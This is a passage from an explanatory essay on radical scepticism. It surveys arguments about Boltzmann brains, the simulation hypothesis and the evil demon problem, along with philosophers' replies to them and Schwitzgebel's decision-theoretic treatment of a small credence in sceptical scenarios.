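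None of this shows how large the universe is. Elga doesn't know the real priors and likelihoods, and the model, like Page's, treats me as a random draw from all the observers in a universe. The self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers like me, leads to a very different result. Maggiani imagines a medieval peasant looking at a cloud of a particular shape. A universe with endless Boltzmann brains contains far more observers who seem to see exactly that cloud than one without them, so under this rule the peasant should become nearly certain of living in such a universe. Maggiani concludes that the rule leads to scepticism with or without modern cosmology.

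### Treating cosmology as incomplete

Elga's method favours hypotheses that were not far-fetched to begin with. Maggiani suggests a mundane one, that the standard model of cosmology may be an effective theory, which works only within a limited range.

Physicists use such theories all the time. For example, they can describe a solid as continuous although it consists of atoms. The equations give infinite answers when applied at ever smaller scales, so physicists stop at about the size of an atom, a tenth of a nanometre. The details they leave out affect larger scales only through a few quantities, which they can measure. Quantum field theory, the basis of particle physics, has the same problem at very short distances. Physicists can accept its results at the scales they have tested and still expect a deeper theory to replace it at shorter ones. Effective realism is the view that we should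 believe such a theory only within its range.

Maggiani argues that cosmology is in a similar position. The standard model fits what astronomers observe, but extending it until Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers undermines the evidence for it. Carroll estimates that even one such brain would take around 10^(10⁶⁶) years to form, and nobody has evidence that the model still applies then. It could stop applying if the vacuum decays or dark energy changes. Dark energy might grow until it tears apart galaxies, atoms and finally space itself (a Big Rip), or weaken enough for gravity to pull everything back together (a Big Crunch).

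On this view, the paradox shows only that current cosmology is incomplete. Observations support the model for the times it was meant to describe but give little or no support to extending it forever. Nobody has to assign a prior of zero, so Kotzen's conspiracy and Elga's sensors cause no difficulty.

The comparison with quantum field theory is imperfect, however. An infinite answer is a sign that something is wrong with the theory itself. The standard model of cosmology gives finite answers about the distant future. We can't have evidence for those answers, but they could still be true.

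Maggiani concedes something close to this. Even if each theory that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains has a low prior, their combined prior may not be low. Unless the random-draw rule is right, we can be confident that we are not Boltzmann brains only if we assume that universes where they predominate are improbable, and Maggiani doesn't claim to justify that assumption.

The reply also depends on the deceived observers being far away. In a story that Elga attributes to the philosopher Hartry Field, a man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program stimulating them is labeled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He has reason to worry about his own situation, and learning that cosmology is incomplete wouldn't help him.

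### Trusting the physics of computers

The simulation argument also relies on evidence that its conclusion could undermine. Bostrom uses physics to estimate how many people future computers could simulate. But if we are in a simulation, the only physics we have studied is the physics inside it.

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, sets out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true.

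1. *Good Evidence*: I have good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
2. *Impoverished Evidence*: I have no evidence that bears on whether I am in a simulation, so I can't even appeal to my having two real human hands.
3. *Parity of Evidence*: I know at least as much about my own body as I do about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs the first claim to show that simulated people could be very numerous. He needs the second because the indifference principle sets his credence only if he has no better evidence. He must therefore reject the third, and so trust the physics of computation while doubting whether he has real hands. Birch calls this selective scepticism and sees no good reason for it.

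Bostrom answers this kind of objection in the 2025 FAQ by considering both possibilities. If we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computers is accurate and the original argument applies. If we are in one, simulations exist and the third of his three options is true. Either way, at least one of the options is true. He adds that the argument starts from our ordinary beliefs rather than from doubt, and then gives empirical reasons for revising some of them.

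Birch had already discussed a version of this answer. If I am in a simulation, it doesn't follow that almost everyone is, because computers in the outer world might be able to simulate only a few people. Bostrom would then have to add "I am in a simulation" as a fourth option, and the indifference principle would no longer determine how probable that option is.

Birch illustrates this by changing an example from Bostrom, who compares being simulated to carrying a gene that has no noticeable effects. Suppose I hear that 60% of people carry the gene, but I know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Birch denies that my credence in being a carrier must be at least 60%.

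In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter showed that Birch had stated this point incorrectly. The statement "if I am not a carrier, 60% of people are" is true if 60% of people are carriers, and it is also true if I am one. Someone who learned only that the statement is true should therefore be at least 60% confident of being a carrier. Birch accepted the error and restated the principle to account for whether the evidence is accurate, which is more likely for someone outside a simulation. The commenter replied that the dispute is then about what people in simulations would observe.

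A calculation supports both of them. Suppose that every whole percentage from 0 to 100 was equally likely to be the true figure, and that carriers hear one of the 101 percentages at random. If I hear 60%, my credence in being a carrier should be

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 56%

because on average half of all people are carriers, while 40% are non-carriers if the true figure is 60%. So Birch is right that the credence can be lower than the figure I hear. But if I hear 99%, it should still be about 98%, and Bostrom's argument concerns fractions close to 100%. The result changes completely if carriers seldom hear such a high figure. If only one carrier in a million heard 99%, hearing it would reduce my credence in being a carrier to about 0.5%.

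Bostrom's argument therefore needs a premise about how often people in simulations find physics that seems to allow powerful computers. He can say that simulators who simulate their own ancestors would copy the physics of their own world. Birch replies that we have no reason to assume simulators would be honest about physics. They wouldn't need powerful computers to make such machines appear to exist, since they could simulate the experiences of a single person who believes in them.

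Birch accepts that selective scepticism is reasonable for someone with an exact duplicate. Dr. Evil and his copy have the same beliefs about physics, and Dr. Evil learned his from the real world, so each man can trust those beliefs while wondering which one he is. But if bananas looked a different colour to the copy, neither could be sure what colour bananas are. Simulated people need not match anyone outside the simulation that closely.

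In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz (2026) blames the indifference principle instead. On a simple version of the simulation argument, people will create many simulated beings in the future, so I am probably one of them. But I know that I am not living in the future. The argument for Boltzmann brains has a similar fault, because it relies on what we know from physics, but we also know that we live on a planet about 150 million kilometres from a star, which is false if we are Boltzmann brains. Schwarz says that we must either distrust our empirical methods or reject the indifference principle, and he rejects the principle.

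A defender of indifference can reply that the principle applies only to a description of the universe that leaves out where we are, since anyone who knows that they live on a planet already knows that they are not a bare Boltzmann brain. The defender can believe that description while doubting that they live on a planet, but then has to explain how anyone could have learned the description without also learning that they live on a planet.

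Schwarz admits that the self-undermining charge is weaker against simulations. If Chalmers is right that there are tables and trees in a simulation, people's methods for finding out what exists around them still work there. People go wrong only about what doesn't exist, for instance when they conclude that there is no world beyond their own. Schwarz grants that believing on empirical grounds that one lives in a simulation may then not be unstable or incoherent.

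He still gives the hypothesis very little credence. He compares the outer world to angels made of ectoplasm that might fill a café without interacting with ordinary matter, and says we should not add layers of reality unnecessarily. He acknowledges that this begs the question against someone who thinks we are in a simulation. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because people already build simpler simulated worlds but have never made such an angel.

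## Decide what to believe and do when nothing excludes the scenario

Most people dismiss the idea that they are brains in vats or Boltzmann brains much as Schwarz dismisses the simulation, without an argument that would persuade a believer. A deceived person who did the same would be wrong, even though they would seem to have the same grounds as everyone else.

### Whether the victim is reasonable

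Suppose a demon has given someone all the experiences you have had since birth. The victim seems to remember what you remember and reasons as carefully as you do. If nobody is deceiving you, you know a great deal about your surroundings, while the victim knows almost nothing about theirs. Yet according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, most philosophers who have discussed the case feel that the victim is no less justified than you in believing that they have hands.

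Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used such a case in 1983 against reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman had proposed in 1979. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process, such as seeing or remembering, that is reliable in the kind of environment the believer is in.

1. The victim's beliefs are as justified as ours.
2. The processes that produce the victim's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
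3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

If Chalmers is right, premise 2 is false for people who have spent their lives in a complete simulation, since most of their beliefs about cups and tables are true. The premise is much more plausible for someone whose brain went into a vat last night.

Goldman first replied that justification depends on whether a process is reliable in normal worlds, meaning worlds where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. Perception is reliable there, so the victim's beliefs can be justified. But clairvoyance could then never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked. The definition also makes it trivial that our general beliefs about the world are justified, when someone worried about deception wants to find out whether they are.

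He later distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which people have when they can't be blamed for relying on an unreliable one. Laurence BonJour objected that the victim seems just as justified as we are. Blamelessness doesn't seem to be all we share with the victim, because someone brainwashed by captors is blameless too, and the victim's beliefs seem to have more in their favour than that person's.

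Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña judge the victim's methods by two standards. The methods are unreliable in the victim's actual environment, but would be reliable in a more hospitable one. Goldman doubted that ordinary people have both standards in mind when they call a belief justified. Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer instead judge methods by their reliability in the believer's home world, the kind of environment that gives the believer's thoughts their content. Someone who grew up on Earth and entered a vat last night passes this test, because their eyes were reliable on Earth. A bare Boltzmann brain has no home world, so it is hard to see how the test could apply.

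Baysan argues that reliabilists don't need to change their theory. One way to defend this is to treat reliability as a disposition. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it won't break, and good eyesight might similarly still be reliable when a demon prevents it from working.

Other philosophers accept that the victim is unjustified but add that the victim has an excuse. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has done something wrong but isn't to blame. Madison's *On justifications and excuses* examines this reply critically. The brainwashed believer is a problem for this reply too, because an excuse doesn't capture why the victim's careful reasoning is better than the brainwashed believer's.

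None of these theories gives the victim a better method. Someone who stopped trusting perception would avoid many false beliefs if they were a victim, but would lose many true ones if they were not. An ordinary observer therefore needs some other reason to dismiss the scenario, or an argument that none is needed.

### Whether experience is enough

James Pryor's dogmatism is the view that experience often justifies a belief directly. On this view, as Moretti explains in *In defence of dogmatism*, an experience of a hand can justify me in believing that there is a hand without any independent justification for believing something else. I don't first have to show that I am not in a vat. I could lose this justification if I learned that someone had been filling the room with plastic hands.

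Roger White objected that this conflicts with Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis that there is a hand in front of me, F the hypothesis that there is no hand but something makes it look exactly as if there were, and E the experience of seeming to see a hand. F predicts E with certainty, so

P(F | E) = P(F) / P(E) ≥ P(F)

Having the experience therefore can't make F less probable. Suppose that before I look, I give H a probability of 90% and F a probability of 1%, and that in the remaining 9% of cases I would see no hand. When I see what looks like a hand, I can rule out those remaining cases. The probability of H rises to 90/91, or about 98.9%, and that of F rises from 1% to about 1.1%. I am now more confident that there is a hand, but slightly less confident that I am not looking at a fake.

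My credence that the hand is real also can't rise above the 99% I initially gave to not being deceived in this way. The course handout *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) explains White's conclusion that I need independent justification for rejecting the deception before experience can justify my belief that the hand is real.

Moretti denies that dogmatism contradicts the Bayesian account of evidence. Holding a belief reasonably may require confidence in something the belief isn't based on. My belief in the hand might be based only on the experience, even though I couldn't reasonably hold it without a low credence in F. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why a low credence in F is reasonable.

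A dogmatist could also change the rules of probability. In the standard theory, my credences in F and in its denial must add up to 1. David Jehle and Brian Weatherson suggested a theory based on a weaker logic, in which I can start with little confidence in either. Critics have replied that a version of White's objection still applies. In *Probability and Scepticism* (2014), Weatherson argues that if we know from experience that we are not brains in vats, then we don't always learn from evidence by following Bayes' rule. People who want to keep the rule need a reason, independent of the experience, for their low initial credence in the deception.

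### Better explanations and unearned trust

Jonathan Vogel argued in 1990 that the real world explains our experience better than a deception does. For example, nobody ever sees two bricks in the same place. If bricks are solid objects in space, this follows from what they are. In a computer, each brick is a record that includes some coordinates, and two records can contain the same coordinates unless the programmer has added a rule to prevent it. The deception therefore needs an extra rule to explain the same experience.

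A sceptic will ask why the better explanation is more likely to be true. We can't reply that good explanations have usually turned out to be true, because a deceived observer would seem to remember the same successes. *The abductivist reply to skepticism* finds fatal objections to most versions of Vogel's strategy, but defends versions on which we can know without relying on experience that virtues such as simplicity count in favour of a hypothesis.

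Even then, the advantage may be small. If each extra yes-or-no detail halves a hypothesis's prior probability, twenty extra details would make a deception about a million times less probable than the real world, but three would make it only eight times less probable. A deceiver could run a program that works out what a real world would be like and shows it to the victim. Most of the description would be the same physics, so the deceiver might add little to it. That would fit Bradley's finding that simplicity favours the real world only slightly. Vogel's argument is also less useful against Boltzmann brains, which need no programmer.

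Crispin Wright holds that we may trust that there is an external world without first having evidence for it. He shows why we need this trust by discussing G. E. Moore, who held up his hands and concluded that external things exist. In *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007), Wright argues that Moore's experience supports the existence of hands only given the background information that there is a material world and that the senses are a fairly reliable guide to it. If Moore had reason to think he was a handless brain in a vat, the same experience would instead support a conclusion about the computer producing it.

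All our evidence about the world depends on this background information, so we can't use that evidence to establish it. If we had to establish it first, we could never investigate anything. This is a good argument for relying on our senses, but it isn't clear how confident it allows us to be. By White's calculation, I can't be 99% confident that I have hands unless I am at least 99% confident that I am not a handless victim of deception. Wright's permission must therefore cover high confidence without evidence, but our need to assume something before we can investigate doesn't show that it is likely to be true.

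A permission of this kind would normally lapse if we found a positive reason for doubt, so it is most useful against a vat that nobody has any reason to suspect. Cosmologists who worry about Boltzmann brains and people who accept Bostrom's simulation argument think they have found such a reason.

### Evidence that a victim would lack

Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything the person knows. Elga mentions how this view could be used against the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains. Ordinary people have handled phones and sat at tables. If those facts are part of their evidence, their evidence rules out that they are bare brains in empty space.

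This would change the calculation for a perfect deception. The odds stay the same only if my evidence is an experience that the victim would also have. If my evidence is the fact that there is a table in front of me, its probability is zero if I am a bare brain with nothing around it. The victim might still be as justified as I am. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) argues that radically different things can play the role of evidence in justifying beliefs, so a fact about a table could justify my belief while something else justifies the victim's.

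But a victim who accepts Williamson's theory will think they have the same evidence as I do. Suppose 100 people seem to see a table, and only one is really looking at a table. If they all rely on the theory, they will all conclude that their evidence rules out deception, and 99 will be wrong. Williamson can say that those 99 have misjudged their evidence. The theory may correctly describe what an ordinary observer has and a victim lacks, but it doesn't give an observer a way to check which of the two they are.

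A fluctuation can also produce real tables. In *Lessons from the Void*, Saad uses "Boltzmann bubble" for a region of matter that forms by chance and contains creatures with working bodies. Wherever Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers, the inhabitants of such bubbles generally would too, as with the planets that form by chance in universe B. What those inhabitants get wrong depends on the bubble's size.

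| What forms by chance | Real interactions with tables | What its inhabitants get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A bare brain | None | Nearly everything, if it has beliefs |
| A person and the nearest two metres | Only since the bubble formed | Their past and everything farther away |
| A planet's surface with millions of years of history | A lifetime of them | Much of what lies beyond the planet |
| A region the size of the known universe | A lifetime of them | Little, since they are like ordinary observers |

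The people on the planet have used real tables and phones, so evidence about those objects doesn't rule out their situation. Saad thinks their everyday beliefs might well count as knowledge, but doubts that their astronomical data would be trustworthy. Those data are their reason for accepting a theory that predicts bubbles, so the charge of cognitive instability applies again even if Williamson is right about evidence.

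Saad also compares ordinary observers in such a universe to a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of fake ones. The driver's belief is true only by luck, and many philosophers deny that the driver knows there is a barn, though Saad acknowledges that others disagree. If deceived duplicates elsewhere in the universe can similarly prevent us from knowing things, Williamson's theory gives us much less evidence than it seemed to.

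Saad's own solution starts from a view like Dretske's. Perhaps an experience of a blue triangle requires a brain state that would reliably vary with blue triangles under the right conditions. A bare Boltzmann brain would have no such state. If the right conditions depend on evolution, smaller bubbles contain no conscious creatures either.

Saad proposes a law that would exclude larger bubbles by distributing experiences across the whole universe so as to give its inhabitants as much knowledge as possible, while keeping the distribution reasonably simple. Whether a particular brain was conscious would then depend on the state of the entire universe. Saad admits that we would need to explain why the law happens to protect observers from deception, but points out that physical ways of avoiding Boltzmann brains can also require remarkable coincidences. The main reason to believe in such a law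 is that it would solve this problem and some related ones in physics, which is weak support for so large a claim about consciousness.

### How philosophers answer the sceptic

Between 15 October and 16 November 2020, PhilPapers surveyed philosophers at departments around the world, mostly in English-speaking countries. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 1,785 (23%) of the 7,685 people they invited completed the survey. They warn that respondents may not be typical.

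PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports how 1,764 philosophers answered the question "External world: idealism, skepticism, or non-skeptical realism?" Of these, 79.5% accepted or leaned towards non-sceptical realism, 6.6% idealism (the view that reality is fundamentally mental) and 5.4% scepticism. The philosophers weren't asked how confident they were, so a realist could still have some credence in being deceived.

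Another question was which response to external-world scepticism is strongest. It went to a randomly chosen sixth of the participants and to others who volunteered to answer more questions. PhilPapers counts 931 respondents, who could choose more than one answer. The survey listed the responses only by name, so the descriptions in the table are approximate.

| Response | Main idea | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this one |
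|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | We have practical reasons to set scepticism aside | 22.8% | 18.3% |
| Abductive | The real world best explains our experience | 22.1% | 17.2% |
| Epistemic externalist | Knowledge or justification can depend on facts we are unaware of | 18.9% | 14.6% |
| Dogmatist | Experience justifies belief directly | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Contextualist | The standard for "knowing" varies with the conversation | 10.7% | 7.7% |
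| Semantic externalist | A lifelong victim could not think that it was one | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Far more philosophers therefore agree that the sceptic is wrong than agree on why. Putnam's kind of reply was the least popular, although 58% of those who answered a separate question accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content. Many philosophers evidently accept his premise about meaning but do not think it gives the best answer to scepticism.

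### A small credence in being badly wrong

Someone who isn't sure which of these replies works can't be certain they aren't deceived. Suppose, using invented figures, that I am 95% confident that some reply justifies dismissing deception entirely, and that I would give deception a credence of 2% if none did. My overall credence in being deceived should then be 5% of 2%, or 0.1%.

Schwitzgebel (2014) reaches a similar figure in *1% Skepticism* by considering particular scenarios. He counts a scenario as radically sceptical if much of what we ordinarily take for granted is badly wrong in it. He gives about 0.1% each to dreaming, being in a small or unstable simulation, and cosmological possibilities such as being a Boltzmann brain or the brief creation of an indifferent god. He adds a little for scenarios he may have overlooked and puts the total between 0.1% and 1%, though he says it could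 be ten times higher or lower.

The figure for dreaming shows how he arrives at such numbers. He thinks dreams are sketchier than waking life, but gives a 20% chance that he is wrong. If he is wrong, he thinks there is a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary afternoons in his office. Multiplying these gives 4%. He takes 5% of that, because even then he would usually be awake when he had such an experience, and halves the result twice to allow for doubts about his method. This leaves 0.05%, which he treats as roughly 0.1%.

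Schwitzgebel gives less than 0.0001% to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night, because nothing suggests that they did. In a blog discussion (Schwitzgebel 2018), he says he is more interested in "grounded" scenarios, which we have some positive reason to take seriously, than in bare possibilities. The brain in a vat, the most familiar example of a deceived observer, therefore contributes almost nothing to his 1% credence in radically skeptical scenarios.

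Schwitzgebel doesn't think certainty is restored just because a sceptical scenario might undermine the reasons for taking it seriously. If you knew the outside world only through video feeds, and they showed you evidence that video feeds were unreliable, it would be odd to respond by trusting them completely. He agrees that a high credence in one particular scenario, such as being a Boltzmann brain, is probably unstable. A low credence spread over several scenarios doesn't have this problem, and doubt can also spread over several rivals in Elga's model without becoming unstable.

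### Choices that a one per cent doubt would change

If p is my credence in a sceptical scenario, the expected advantage of one action over another is

(1 − p) × (advantage in normal life) + p × (advantage in the scenario)

If p is 1%, the scenario can reverse a choice only if the other action's advantage in the scenario is at least 99 times the first action's advantage in normal life. That can happen when the choice matters a great deal in the scenario, or when the two actions are almost equally good in normal life.

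Schwitzgebel once tried to fly while walking across an empty campus. He had been reading about dreams, and his credence that he was dreaming had risen to about 0.3%. He later assigned rough values to the outcomes.

| Action | Dreaming (0.3%) | Awake (99.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | Even chance of flying (+100) or failing (−1.05) | −0.1 |
| Walk | −1 | 0 |

Leaping has an expected value of about +0.05 and walking about −0.003. For that reason, and because nobody was around to see him, he leapt, but he did not fly. With these values, leaping is better only if the credence in dreaming is above about 0.2%, so someone with his usual credence of 0.1% should keep walking.

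On another occasion he was undecided between weeding the garden and reading Borges. Weeding had an immediate value of −1 and a later value of 4, while reading had an immediate value of 2 and a later value of 1, so each totalled 3. He supposed that in a sceptical scenario there would be an even chance that the later benefits never arrived. A 1% credence in such a scenario lowers the value of reading to 2.995 and that of weeding to 2.980, so he read. But if weeding had been even 1% better, the sceptical possibility would not have changed his decision. Nor does that possibility give anyone a reason to spend their retirement savings early.

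Most sceptical scenarios don't favour one action over another. A bare Boltzmann brain won't last long enough to read a page or pull up a weed, so the second term in the formula is practically zero and the choice depends on what would happen if your life is normal. Schwitzgebel reasoned similarly while his plane was descending through fog. He put the chance of dying in a crash at about one in a million, and thought it at least ten times more likely that he would die that day because he was in a short-lived simulation that was about to end. But he could do nothing about the simulation, so he had no reason to behave differently.

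Other scenarios may cancel each other out. One god might punish people for trying to fly, and another might reward them for it. Schwitzgebel gives each possibility a credence of perhaps one in 10³⁰ and assumes that they balance. This works only if neither god is noticeably more likely than the other. The assumption needs more defence when the rewards and punishments are extreme, because even a tiny difference in credence could then outweigh everything else.

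A scenario provides much clearer guidance if it includes a specific reason to act, such as the threat to Dr. Evil's copy. A prisoner facing execution has less reason to think the situation is unreal, but Schwitzgebel suggests the prisoner could still try imagining the executioner turning into a dog. That might work in a dream and does no harm in real life, as long as the prisoner doesn't neglect a real chance to escape.

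Doubts about other people's minds should have very little effect on how we treat them. If I thought there was a 0.2% chance that a companion felt nothing, the expected harm of hurting them would fall by only 0.2%. Schwitzgebel still thinks it would be wrong to tell his seriously ill father, as if in earnest, that there was a 99.8% chance that he existed. He would rather invite his father to share the doubt, so that each doubted the other a little.
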